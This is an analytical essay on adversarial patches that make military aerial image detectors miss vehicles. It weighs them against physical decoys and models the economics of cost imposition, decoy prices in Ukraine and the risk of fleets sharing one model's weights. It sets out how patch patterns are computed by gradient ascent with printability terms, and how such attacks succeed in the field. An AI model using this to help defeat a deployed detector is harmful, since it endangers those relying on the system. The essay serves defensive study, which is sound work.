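# Reusable attacks on military AI and the strategy of making deception too expensive

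## What is an adversarial exploit, and how does it differ from a decoy?

An adversarial exploit is a repeatable way of changing what a sensor records so that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model gives a wrong output. In the best-known kind, a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof stops an image-recognition program from reporting the vehicle, although a person looking at the same photograph would see it immediately. A decoy is a much older device, a physical object or emitter built to pass for a real target, such as a rubber tank or a transmitter that imitates a radar. Both matter to armed forces that use image models to search drone and satellite pictures for targets, because their opponents have reason to disrupt the search.

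In any such contest, the fielding side is the military that uses the AI system and wants its outputs to be right, and the deceiver is the opponent who hides real targets from that AI or shows it false ones. Either side may be the attacker. A commander who covers his advancing tanks with printed patterns is a deceiver, and so is one who paints the roofs of parked trucks to protect them from attack drones.

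### How an image model comes to recognise a vehicle

People mark the cars in thousands of photographs, and a training program adjusts the model until its output matches the marks, without anyone writing a description of a car into it. The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a set of boxes, each with a score. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a common detector has tens of millions of them. For each batch of photographs, the program measures the loss, which is how far the model's output is from the marked boxes. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. These values together make up the gradient, and the program uses them to shift each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the weights encode patterns of colour and shape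 that tend to go with cars.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a car detector this way so they could attack it. They started with YOLOv3, a widely used detector already trained on everyday photographs, then trained it further on 20,306 small overhead images with the cars marked and set aside another 5,078 for testing.

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model works on new, unlabelled pictures. The weights normally don't change during deployment, and a manufacturer can cheaply copy the file that contains them onto thousands of drones. Sharing one file saves money on labelled images and computing time, which are expensive, and means engineers need to test only one version. However, two drones with the same file produce the same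 output from the same picture, including the same mistakes.

A model's weights hold something narrower than a person's idea of a car. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard, traces this weakness to how models learn. A model learns only from its training examples, so it works on images that resemble them but may fail on others, and an opponent can invent endless artificial variations. Hava Siegelmann, who started a research programme on such deceptions at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told *Communications of the ACM* about a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which a vision system classified as a herd of cows.

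### How a deceiver computes a pattern

The cow pictures look like something a person might think of. Most adversarial patterns do not, because they come out of a calculation, and the calculation is nearly the one that trained the model. In training, the picture stays fixed and the program changes the weights to reduce the error. A deceiver who has the model keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the error. With w for the weights, x for the pixel values, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the two procedures are:

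training: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

attack: x ← x + η · ∂L/∂x

The second line describes finding which change to each pixel would raise the model's error fastest, making a small change of that kind to every pixel, and repeating the process. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, whose group published one of the first attacks of this type in 2013, described it to Communications of the ACM as "fighting machine learning with machine learning".

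Du and colleagues wanted a pattern for car roofs, so they let the calculation change only a small rectangle. They filled it with random colours and pasted it onto the cars in several hundred photographs of the place where they meant to use it. Each time they varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast at random, to allow for sloppy printing and changing light. They ran the pictures through the detector, and an optimiser then altered the colours of the rectangle so as to reduce this sum:

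highest objectness score in the picture + 0.01 × unprintable colour + 2.5 × roughness

The objectness score, between 0 and 1, is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. Since the picture does contain cars, lowering the score increases the detector's error. The second term grows as the colours move away from those a printer can reproduce, and the third grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.

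The third term, for roughness, can make the pattern more effective as well as easier to print. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran much the same procedure with different weightings, for strips placed around a car. Without the roughness term, their pattern cut objectness scores by 33 per cent on average. A moderate weighting cut them by about 80 per cent, but a very heavy one cut them by only 47 per cent, because the pattern had smoothed out into almost a single colour.

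Such a calculation produces an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to make an image model miss or misname an object. When Du and colleagues pasted their roof patch into test photographs of a street, the detector's scores fell by 71 per cent on average. A rectangle of random colours lowered them by 29 per cent, so part of the effect comes simply from covering the roof.

A deceiver with many vehicles needs a patch that works on more than one picture, which is harder to make than a patch for a single picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference in simulated drone images. When a separate patch was computed for each of 24 overhead views, every patch defeated the model on its own picture. A single patch for all vehicles succeeded on 58 per cent of the same views when the optimiser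 could use any colours, and on 42 per cent when it was limited to printable ones. Over the full set of test images, which included slanting views and greater heights, the printable patch succeeded 13 per cent of the time and a plain grey square 8 per cent. Striking pictures of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output often come from patches made for a single image, so they can overstate how well a reusable exploit would work.

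### From pixels to printed objects

All the results so far come from digital attacks, in which the experimenters changed pixel values in an image file. A deceiver in a war can rarely do that, because the file is inside the other side's drone. Du and colleagues therefore consider digital attacks useful mainly for producing training examples that harden a model. The deceiver can instead change the scene in front of the camera, but a physical attack has to work despite everything between the object and the pixels.

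Shrestha and colleagues list the main losses. Printers have a limited range of colours, vehicles have limited flat surface, and distance blurs fine detail. In their set-up, one image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spanned only about 36 pixels. Any texture finer than a pixel averaged away before it reached the model.

Printed patches can still work. Du and colleagues printed theirs on sheets of coated paper of about one square metre, fixed them to three cars, and filmed the cars from a drone at 60 metres and from the tenth floor of a building. Without patches, the cars in the car park scored above 0.9. In one published frame, two of them with patches on their roofs scored 0.315 and 0.396, below the team's detection threshold of 0.5. The averages varied much more. With patches, a white car averaged three quarters of its normal score when stationary in a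 sunny car park and a fifth in the shade of a street.

Strips laid on the ground around a car beat the roof patch in computer tests but did worse than the patch outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and viewpoint change how the strips line up with the car, whereas a patch on the roof moves with it.

Conditions favoured the deceiver in the test by Du and colleagues, who knew the detector completely and had computed each patch from photographs of the test site. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they tried their own printed decals. However, their trial could only show that the success rate was no higher than 13.3 per cent. Simulation had given 12.1 per cent, so the result does not rule out that the decals worked as well as predicted. Together, the evidence suggests that physical exploits exist, but that digital success rates do not reliably predict success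 in the field.

### What the deceiver has to know

Calculating the gradient requires the target model's weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and it is the worst case for the fielding side. Du and colleagues consider it realistic when the fielding side has taken its detector from a public source, or when the deceiver has obtained and reverse-engineered a copy.

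A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. If the attacker can submit images and read the outputs, as with a commercial online service, NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can't query an enemy drone this way, and must instead train a substitute model, compute a pattern against it, and hope that the pattern also works on the real target. When an exploit computed on one model works on a different one, researchers call it transfer. According to Biggio, transfer happens because different models tend to learn the same correlations from the data, especially when they are trained on the same public image collections. It is far from certain, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made for one version of YOLO did poorly against the next. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial car detectors, still treats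 transfer as the most practical setting for an attacker, who will rarely know what protections the other side has added.

Whether an exploit transfers is a question only between different models. Drones that carry the same weights run the same model, so a deceiver who has taken one apart has white-box knowledge of all of them.

An adversarial exploit can be made without an optimiser. NIST describes a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 deliberate evasions. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred images, which did not require gradients. A trick like this is still an adversarial exploit if it works again.

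### The inflatable tanks of 1944

The US Army activated the 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, later known as the Ghost Army, on 20 January 1944. According to the National WWII Museum, the unit carried out 22 deception operations in nine months using inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and sound effects. The unit's official history, quoted on the web page *Inside the 23rd*, lists a rubber tank at 93 pounds and a real one at 32 tons. The men inflated the tanks with air compressors and camouflaged them badly on purpose so that German reconnaissance aircraft would spot them. The web history *23rd Headquarters Special Troops* describes how they used the dummies at Brest in August 1944 to make the besieging American force look larger and help persuade the German commander to surrender.

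These tanks showed the enemy a false target, while the roof patches of Du and colleagues hide a real one. The fielding side wastes ammunition and attention on a false target and leaves a hidden one alone. This difference does not fully separate decoys from exploits, because exploits can also create false targets. In 2018, students at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that made a Google image service classify it as a rifle from various angles.

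A decoy and an adversarial exploit deceive for different reasons. A rubber tank works because it has the shape and markings of a real tank, so it has a chance against a photo interpreter, an image model, and next year's image model. The Belfer Center report is right that the two cases share a weakness, since German analysts and modern software both matched patterns in images, but an exploit's computed pattern need not resemble anything. It works because of a peculiarity in one set of weights, so an observer without that peculiarity sees only a strange sheet of paper.

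A deceiver pays a discovery cost once, to find and test an exploit, and a cost per use each time he applies a decoy or exploit to another target. For inflatable tanks, most of the money goes into the cost per use. The dummy is fairly easy to design, but each one needs its own rubber, space on a truck and a crew with a compressor. For an adversarial patch, the hard work comes at the start, in getting hold of a model or a good substitute, computing the pattern and testing it outdoors. After that, each copy only has to be printed, and it should work as well as the last against any drone with the same weights.

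A military that cannot make its AI impossible to fool may turn to cost imposition, which here means making each deception cost the deceiver more than the protected target is worth to him. Is raising the cost pointless if he can reuse a flaw almost for free?

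## Why might it be enough to make deception cost more than the target is worth?

A defence can work even if it sometimes fails, as long as beating it costs an opponent more than he gains. American strategists developed this idea during the Cold War, and economists who study computer crime reached a very similar one.

### Cost imposition in the Cold War

In 1968 Andrew Marshall took over strategic studies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a history for the Pentagon, he drew on research on organisational behaviour and the Harvard Business School's work on company strategy. His 1972 report described relations with the Soviet Union as an essentially endless competition between two sides with limited resources. Planners therefore had to choose a strategy for each part of the competition before choosing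 a weapon, and the United States had to reach its goals at less cost than the Soviets reached theirs. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, made such "competitive strategies" a major theme of his department.

Cost imposition is one member of this family. Thomas Mahnken, an American scholar of strategy, set out a general framework for it in *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (2014) and distinguished it from denial in *Small States Have Options Too* (2016). Denial makes it physically difficult for an aggressor to get what he wants, while cost imposition tries to convince him that the cost is too high. A detector that no pattern or dummy could fool would be denial. Mahnken's *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (2017) tests whether cost imposition succeeds by whether the costs are low for the side that starts the exchange and high for its competitor.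 He had peacetime rivalry in mind, so applying the test to decoys on a battlefield stretches his doctrine, although the comparison of costs is the same.

American bombers are the usual example of successfully imposing costs on an opponent. The United States kept buying aircraft that could penetrate Soviet airspace, and the Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft. One appraisal put Soviet spending on the missiles alone at $120 billion. In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Ekman (2014), a US Air Force colonel, pointed out that such accounts rarely mention what the United States spent. He calculated that buying the bombers and their tankers cost about $128 billion in 1987 dollars, not including crews, bases and upgrades. He called the case a qualified success, and noted that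 the Soviet air defence command was powerful enough that it might have got its money whatever the Americans did.

Both of his doubts also apply to AI. A better sensor costs money for the side that fields it, and an opponent who gives up on decoys may have done so for other reasons. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, a 2024 article, proposes a method for estimating what an opponent would spend to restore his effectiveness after such a move, but the estimate is a projection that somebody still has to check against what he does.

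### Enough security to make theft unprofitable

Owners of computer systems have a similar problem, since nobody can find and close every hole in a large program. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, measure a system's security by what it costs to find and exploit a flaw in it. The system is secure enough once that cost exceeds what a thief can expect to gain. In their model, the expected profit from one break-in is the loot times the chance of getting it, minus the fine times the chance of being convicted. An owner can make this profit negative without making a break-in impossible. They also warn that when many organisations install the same product, a thief counts the takings from all of them, so no single owner can judge the danger by his own losses.

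Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, disputes the textbook rule that a secure system must withstand every possible attack. If that rule applied to everyone, it would be hard to explain why most people ignore most security advice and come to no regular harm. Herley explains this by arguing that a criminal's average gain, counting failed attempts, has to exceed his average cost, including the cost of finding victims worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use the example of passwords based on a pet's name. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

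Some evidence suggests that real attackers behave this way. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that mass attackers would mostly use a single flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to start using new ones. A large set of recorded attacks supported these predictions. Attackers evidently leave many usable flaws alone because exploiting them is too much work.

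The price of a defence is a poor guide to how much it discourages an attacker, because two defences with very different prices may be equally expensive to break. *Evaluating information security investments* makes this point with a metric called return on attack, which is the gain an attacker expects from a successful attack divided by the losses a defence causes him. For the military fielding the AI, a costly new sensor is therefore worth buying only if it makes deception more expensive or less likely to work.

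The analogy with crime has a weak point. Schechter and Smith assume a thief who will not attack at an expected loss, and they contrast him with terrorists, who might. A general is somewhere in between. He will lose money to take a town, but he has a limited number of dummies, trucks and crews, and he cannot use them elsewhere while he is using them for deception.

### The rule for one more decoy

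For a decoy, the whole comparison fits on one line. Let p be the success rate, meaning the chance that one use works, V the value of a success to the deceiver, and m his cost per use. One more decoy pays only if

p × V > m

Suppose that a successful deception is worth $50,000 and a dummy vehicle costs $10,000. The deceiver profits if dummies work more than one time in five. The fielding side therefore needs a detector that mistakes dummies for real vehicles less than 20 per cent of the time, which is much easier to build than one that never does.

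Better sensors can make deception more expensive. A rubber tank has the right shape on an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera would show that it has no warm engine, its radar return may be wrong, and a radio receiver would pick up no transmissions from it. The deceiver can add a heater, a radar reflector and a transmitter, but each costs money. According to an October 2026 article on deception in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, inflatable armour with these electronic additions is no longer a low-cost tool.

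In the example above, suppose the dummy works 30 per cent of the time. Each one then brings in $15,000 on average, for a profit of $5,000. Now the fielding side adds thermal cameras and radio receivers. If the deceiver spends another $8,000 per dummy to keep his success rate, m rises to $18,000 and he loses $3,000 on each. If he leaves the dummies as they are and the success rate drops to 10 per cent, he loses $5,000 on each. The strategy is at its strongest here, because the deceiver does best to stop making dummies even though some would still have worked.

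A sensor upgrade can still fail Mahnken's test. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding a thermal camera to each of 10,000 drones costs $300 per drone, or $3 million in total. An opponent with 200 dummies could make them convincing again by spending $5,000 to heat each one, or $1 million in total. The upgrade then makes sense only if it deters the opponent from building dummies or if the cameras are useful for something else. A similar imbalance could arise wherever drones greatly outnumber decoys.

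### Decoy prices in Ukraine

The War on the Rocks article gives prices for several exchanges of this kind. Its author served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and later founded a decoy company, Fog Defence. The best-known decoy in the article is the Gerbera, an unarmed Russian foam drone that flies among armed Shahed attack drones. It carries a Luneburg lens, which strengthens its radar echo to resemble a Shahed's. A Gerbera costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

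A decoy breaks even when its success rate equals its price divided by the value of a success. In the table, every dollar the enemy loses counts as a dollar gained. The $300,000 price of a cheap interceptor missile and the $2 million value of a real vehicle are assumptions, and the other prices come from War on the Rocks.

| Decoy | What one success wastes or saves | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
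| Gerbera, $10,000 | Interceptor missile, $300,000 | 3.3% |
| Gerbera, $10,000 | Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | Cannot break even |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile, $216,717 | 4.6% |
| Inflatable vehicle, $100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile, $216,717 | 46% |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | First-person-view drone, $400 | Cannot break even |
| Inflatable vehicle, $100,000 | Real vehicle, $2 million | 5% |

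Gerbera decoys are so cheap compared with the missiles fired at them that Russia would roughly break even if only one in 30 drew a missile. Ukraine responded by building cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which don't change the price of a Gerbera but reduce what Russia gains when one succeeds. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* applies the same reasoning to satellites, arguing that an attack on U.S. networks should cost more than it achieves if the United States relies on many cheap satellites instead of a few very expensive ones.

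On the ground, the attacker's weapon can cost far less than the decoy meant to fool it. High-end inflatable vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into its target through an onboard camera, now costs about $400 in mass production, according to Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces. That excludes the explosive and any special sensor. At that price, the cheapest of these inflatables would have to absorb 25 drones to cover its cost. A decoy meant only to use up drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and War on the Rocks found no documented use of heat-and-radio emitters that cheap.

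An inflatable dummy can still be worth its price if it saves a real vehicle. In the last row of the table, it needs to divert only one in 20 attacks that would otherwise destroy the vehicle. But an opponent with $400 drones can easily afford one for the dummy and another for the vehicle beside it. The dummy then helps only if the opponent believes he has already hit the real vehicle, or is short of pilots or time.

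Some successful deceptions have no obvious cost. In January 2025, Ukrainian soldiers at Pokrovsk wanted to know who held a certain trench, so the person who later wrote the War on the Rocks article made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone overhead filmed two Russian soldiers coming out to search, apparently with a prisoner. The call used equipment the unit already had. The article also describes a September 2026 operation in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove. The corps's commander called deception a key factor, but the corps had also struck Russian drone teams and jammed drones on a large scale, so it is hard to say how much the deception contributed.

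In these cases, the fielding side can estimate a dummy's cost by taking one apart, but V is harder to estimate because it depends on what the opponent hopes to achieve. He may value an hour's free movement more than any vehicle. The decoy rule illustrates Mahnken's warning that nobody can design a competitive strategy against an abstraction. If the fielding side guesses V too low, it will think it has made deception unprofitable when it hasn't.

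These prices need caution because they come from a single article whose author has a commercial interest. Fog Defence develops electronics that imitate military signatures, so it benefits from the finding that inflatables are too expensive and that armies need cheap emitters. Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* also describes the Gerbera as a cheap, simplified relative of the Shahed, made partly of plywood and styrofoam, but gives no price. The comparison with interceptor missiles would hold even if the Gerbera's price were far off, since at $30,000 it would still break even at one success in ten. The comparison with the Sting depends much more on the exact price. "Less than $10,000" could mean $2,000, and at that price a Gerbera could pay even against the cheap interceptor. The figures for inflatables cover only high-end models, and simpler dummies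 may well cost less.

There is even less evidence on p. Berliner Zeitung reports that the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the armed forces by August 2023, and that Ukraine's air force commander later said Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft. Russia may well have wasted expensive missiles this way. But the claim comes from the side that deployed the dummies, and it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it doesn't include how many dummies drew no fire.

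### Mannequins by the roadside

In November 2026, news reports described a decoy aimed specifically at AI. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns. The mannequins imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones along its supply roads. Russian military bloggers say that Ukraine attacks these roads with Hornet-2 drones, which can pick out targets by machine vision, and UNN thinks the mannequins are probably meant to deceive these drones.

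The evidence that the positions were meant to deceive AI-guided drones is weak. Berliner Zeitung traces the story to a 12-second video from the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+, which only supposed that this was their purpose. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, had earlier said that AI can help find targets but a human approves every attack. If so, a mannequin has to fool both a model and a person, and a dressed figure behind a gun might do so.

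UNN says there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Neither report gives a price for the mannequins, so even a good estimate of their success rate would not show whether they are worth the money. They are probably cheap, but every new position needs its own figures and mock gun, and somebody has to set them up beside a road under drone surveillance.

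## What changes when one exploit works against every copy?

Each mannequin protects only one stretch of road, but a computed pattern is easier to repeat and may work against thousands of drones at once if they all carry the same weights. The argument that such sameness is dangerous was first made about office computers and was applied to military image models sixteen years later.

### From Windows to weapons

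*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the world's computers had become a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that they share the same flaws. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Two worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers. They spread quickly because their writers had to guess very little about the next machine.

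"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguishes between spares and variety. A spare computer helps when the first one breaks by chance, but a second Windows computer doesn't protect against a worm that can reach both. An organisation needs a different kind of computer for that, just as a farmer who fears blight grows more than one crop. The report proposes that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

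The trade association that published the report had already criticised Microsoft during the American antitrust case, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out. But according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Geer took this as vindication, although he thought the risks of the near-monopoly were unchanged.

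Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies similar reasoning to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A software flaw in one such weapon probably exists in every identical weapon. He therefore asks armed forces to consider a design's "aggregate damage potential", the harm that all weapons of that type could do if they began to fail together. In one of his examples, eight American F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not revealed the problem. People are less uniform, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake.

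Scharre's main fear is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. An enemy might cause this by breaking into the software, sending false data, or "behavioral hacking", using a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. Adversarial exploits fit that last description, but Scharre did not ask what resources the enemy would need for one.

He recommends that a person approve each attack, so that one error does not lead straight to the next. This works better against false targets than against hidden ones. A person who sees a picture of a rubber tank may notice that it is rubber, but if a pattern stops the model from reporting a truck, nobody receives a picture to review.

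Marcus Comiter's 2019 report for the Belfer Center applied the argument to military systems that learn from data. Military images are expensive to collect and label, so the armed services will be under pressure to share datasets, models and tools. An enemy who steals a shared dataset could find patterns that work against any system trained on it. He might also get a model by capturing equipment. Armies routinely lose drones, and the Pentagon wants models to run on the devices themselves because battlefield networks probably can't send everything to a central computer.

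Comiter also saw an advantage in sharing models, at least in the commercial market. A company that supplies one model to a whole industry may be able to spend more on protecting it than many separate developers could. A shared model may therefore be harder for an attacker to defeat but more rewarding if he succeeds.

The report opens with a terrorist who sticks a few pieces of tape on stop signs so that self-driving cars misread them, and it presents this as a large return on "a $1.50 investment in tape". That price excludes the work of discovering where the tape has to go and walking to each junction.

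### The cost of an exploit that works many times

A deceiver deciding whether to look for an exploit has to count all of these costs. F is the discovery cost. N is the number of uses, meaning how many trucks or other targets he applies the exploit to before it stops working, not how many drones it fools. The success rate p, the value V and the cost per use m are defined as in the decoy rule.

Each use gains him p × V on average and costs him m. After N uses he has made N times the difference, and this has to cover what he spent on discovery. The exploit pays when

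N × (p × V − m) > F

Dividing both sides by N and moving m to the right gives

p × V > F/N + m

The right-hand side is the average cost per use. If F is zero, the rule becomes the earlier one for decoys, p × V > m. If F is large, the average depends mainly on N. A discovery cost of $1 million adds $1 million to the cost of hiding a single truck, but only $1,000 per truck when the deceiver hides a thousand.

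If the fielding side raises the one-time cost F by one dollar, the average cost of a use rises by only 1/N dollars, or a tenth of a cent for a thousand trucks, whereas raising the per-use cost m by one dollar raises the average by the full dollar.

A model can thus be expensive to defeat and still be a good target. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it, so that software companies could compete on security. That measure, which corresponds to F, could help an army choose between two detectors, but it cannot show whether attacking either would be profitable. Schechter and Smith came closer to the full rule by considering a thief who uses a single flaw against many installations of the same product.

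### An invented example with a thousand trucks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deceiver wants to hide 1,000 trucks from drones that all run the same model. Each truck that escapes is worth $100,000 to him. A printed pattern works half the time, so each use gains him $50,000 on average. Finding and testing the pattern costs $5 million, and printing and fitting each copy costs $500. He could instead protect each truck with a $10,000 decoy that also works half the time.

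The exploit costs him $5.5 million in total, or $5,500 per truck, while the decoys would cost $10 million. Each use of the pattern leaves him $49,500 after printing, so he recovers the discovery cost by the 102nd truck. The exploit becomes cheaper than decoys at the 527th truck. An army with only 300 trucks would profit from the exploit but would profit more from decoys.

The table shows what happens when one of these figures changes.

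| Case | Average cost per use | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit as described | $5,500 | $44.5 million |
| Discovery cost doubles to $10 million | $10,500 | $39.5 million |
| Discovery cost triples to $15 million | $15,500 | $34.5 million |
| Cost per use rises from $500 to $5,500 | $10,500 | $39.5 million |
| Exploit stops working after 50 uses | $100,500 | Loss of $2.5 million |
| Decoys instead of the exploit | $10,000 | $40 million |

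Doubling the discovery cost, F, would be hard for the fielding side's engineers, and it would reduce the deceiver's profit by only about a ninth. To make the exploit unprofitable through F alone, they would have to raise it above $49.5 million, almost ten times its original level. But at $9.5 million decoys would already be as profitable as the exploit, and if F rose further the deceiver would buy decoys instead. He would still be deceiving the drones, at a profit of $40 million.

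For a deceiver with 1,000 trucks, raising the cost per use, m, by $5,000 has the same effect as raising the discovery cost by $5 million. The 1/N rule therefore doesn't always make m the better target, because the choice also depends on what each increase costs the fielding side. The advantage of raising m is that the total added cost grows with the number of trucks the deceiver hides. If he hides 10,000, the extra $5 million of discovery cost falls to $500 per truck, while the extra $5,000 per use adds up to $50 million.

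The same effect could justify the thermal cameras from the previous section's example, which cost $3 million but forced a deceiver with a few dummies to spend only $1 million. If the cameras also meant that each of the thousand trucks needed $5,000 of heat screening for its pattern to work, the deceiver would have to spend another $5 million. A sensor can therefore be worth buying against a large fleet even if it costs too much to use against a few dummies.

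### How long the deceiver expects the exploit to last

The deceiver does worst in the table when his exploit stops working after 50 uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft increases hackers' exploit development costs* describes Microsoft's plan to reduce computer criminals' return on investment, partly by giving them less time to recover their money, which lowers N. The company also aimed to make flaws harder to find and reliable exploits harder to write, which raises F, and it hoped to triple attackers' investment costs. In the truck example, tripling the discovery cost still leaves a profit of $34.5 million, so shortening the exploit's life would matter far more.

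A manufacturer can copy a corrected model to every drone as easily as it copied the flawed one, so a monoculture also simplifies repairs. But a repair helps only after somebody installs it. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it was already six months old, according to Geer and colleagues. Some users did not know how to install patches. Many operators of critical systems knew how but were afraid to change software they relied on, and armed forces have the same reason for caution.

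The deceiver has to pay for discovery before he knows how long the exploit will last. Suppose he sees a 70 per cent chance that it will stop working after 50 trucks and a 30 per cent chance that it will work on all 1,000. He can expect an average of 335 uses, more than the 102 he needs to break even, and a profit of about $11.6 million. Searching for such exploits would be worthwhile even though most of them would lose money. With these figures, the fielding side could make the search unprofitable only by cutting the chance of the exploit working on all 1,000 trucks to below about 5 per cent.

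Once the attacker has paid the discovery cost, he can't get it back by leaving the exploit unused. He therefore gains from every use that brings in more than $500 on average, even if he will never recover the $5 million. A high F can discourage him from starting a search, but it doesn't protect against an exploit that already exists.

The Belfer Center report predicts that some attackers will use an exploit rarely, and may save it for moments of extreme importance, so that the other side does not learn that its systems are vulnerable. If the deceiver in the example used his pattern only ten times, each use would cost him $500,500, and a success would have to be worth more than about $1 million. An exploit that is far too expensive to use for a convoy of ordinary trucks could therefore still threaten a few very valuable targets, such as a headquarters or an air-defence radar.

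This prediction seems to conflict with the report's claim that such flaws cannot be patched. If defenders could do nothing after discovering an exploit, an attacker would have little reason to hold back. But the report also mentions retraining or shutting down compromised systems, so its claim is best taken to mean that no repair removes every possible exploit. A deceiver who loses one pattern could then look for another, but finding it would take further effort.

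### Would a second model help?

In the truck example, the 50 per cent limit does not make deception too expensive. Suppose the fielding side uses two models, each guarding a separate sector of 500 trucks, and the deceiver must spend $5 million on a pattern for each. His average cost rises to $10,500 per truck, the same as if F had doubled. Each half of the fleet is still nearly five times the size at which an exploit starts to pay, although Geer and colleagues expected their limit to remove the danger of a monoculture. The deceiver would save a little by switching to decoys.

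Ten models guarding a hundred trucks each would be enough to make the attack unprofitable. A pattern for one sector would cost $5 million to find and bring in $4.95 million after printing. The attacker would lose only $50,000 per pattern, and the side fielding the models would have to train, test and maintain ten of them to get that margin.

Even this assumes that the models have different flaws. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, often failed on the same inputs. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Ghanem, who writes about software security, argues that engineers should measure how often two systems fail together, since two suppliers may have used the same public data or adapted the same original model. If one pattern defeated both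 models in the truck example, the second model would add nothing to the discovery cost.

### One more drone and one more truck

People who say that an exploit works again "at almost no added cost" may mean the cost of fooling another drone or the cost of protecting another truck. Economists would call both marginal costs, but they behave very differently.

Once a truck carries a working pattern, the deceiver spends nothing more to fool other drones with the same model, however many the fielding side sends. In the cost formula, the extra drones affect p. Suppose a truck has a 50 per cent chance of escaping one drone. If five drones made independent errors, it would escape all of them only about 3 per cent of the time. If all five had the same model and took nearly the same picture, its chance of escaping them all would stay close to 50 per cent. Real drones pass at different heights and in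 different light, so the true figure probably lies between the two. As with spares, buying more copies of a flawed detector adds less protection than the number of drones suggests.

Each additional truck still costs m to protect, which covers printing the pattern, fitting it where a camera can photograph it, and replacing it when mud or weather spoils it. The $500 in the example is a guess, and only field evidence can show whether a usable pattern is that cheap. If m were $20,000, the exploit would cost $25,000 per truck, and decoys would be cheaper however many trucks there were, because m alone would exceed the price of a decoy.

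Computer worms avoid this expense because they copy themselves from machine to machine, while a roof pattern has to be put on each truck separately. The software analogy is therefore right that every copy shares the same flaw, but it is misleading about the cost of exploiting that flaw, which for a physical pattern grows with every vehicle.

Patterns do have an advantage over decoys, because the deceiver must buy a new decoy each time a missile destroys one. A pattern that hides a truck is still on the roof the next day. If a $500 pattern hid the same truck on ten trips, it would cost $50 per trip. The worked example counts only one success per truck, so it may undervalue the exploit.

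However, a durable pattern is of little use if the truck carrying it is soon destroyed, so it needs a high success rate on each trip. A truck with an independent 50 per cent chance of escaping on each trip would survive ten trips less than once in a thousand attempts. At 95 per cent per trip, it would survive all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

Some decoys can also be reused after they succeed, because only those meant to draw fire have to be lost in order to work. The rubber tanks at Brest worked without anyone having to shoot at them, and a crew can deflate such a dummy and use it elsewhere.

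### Decoys also have a discovery cost

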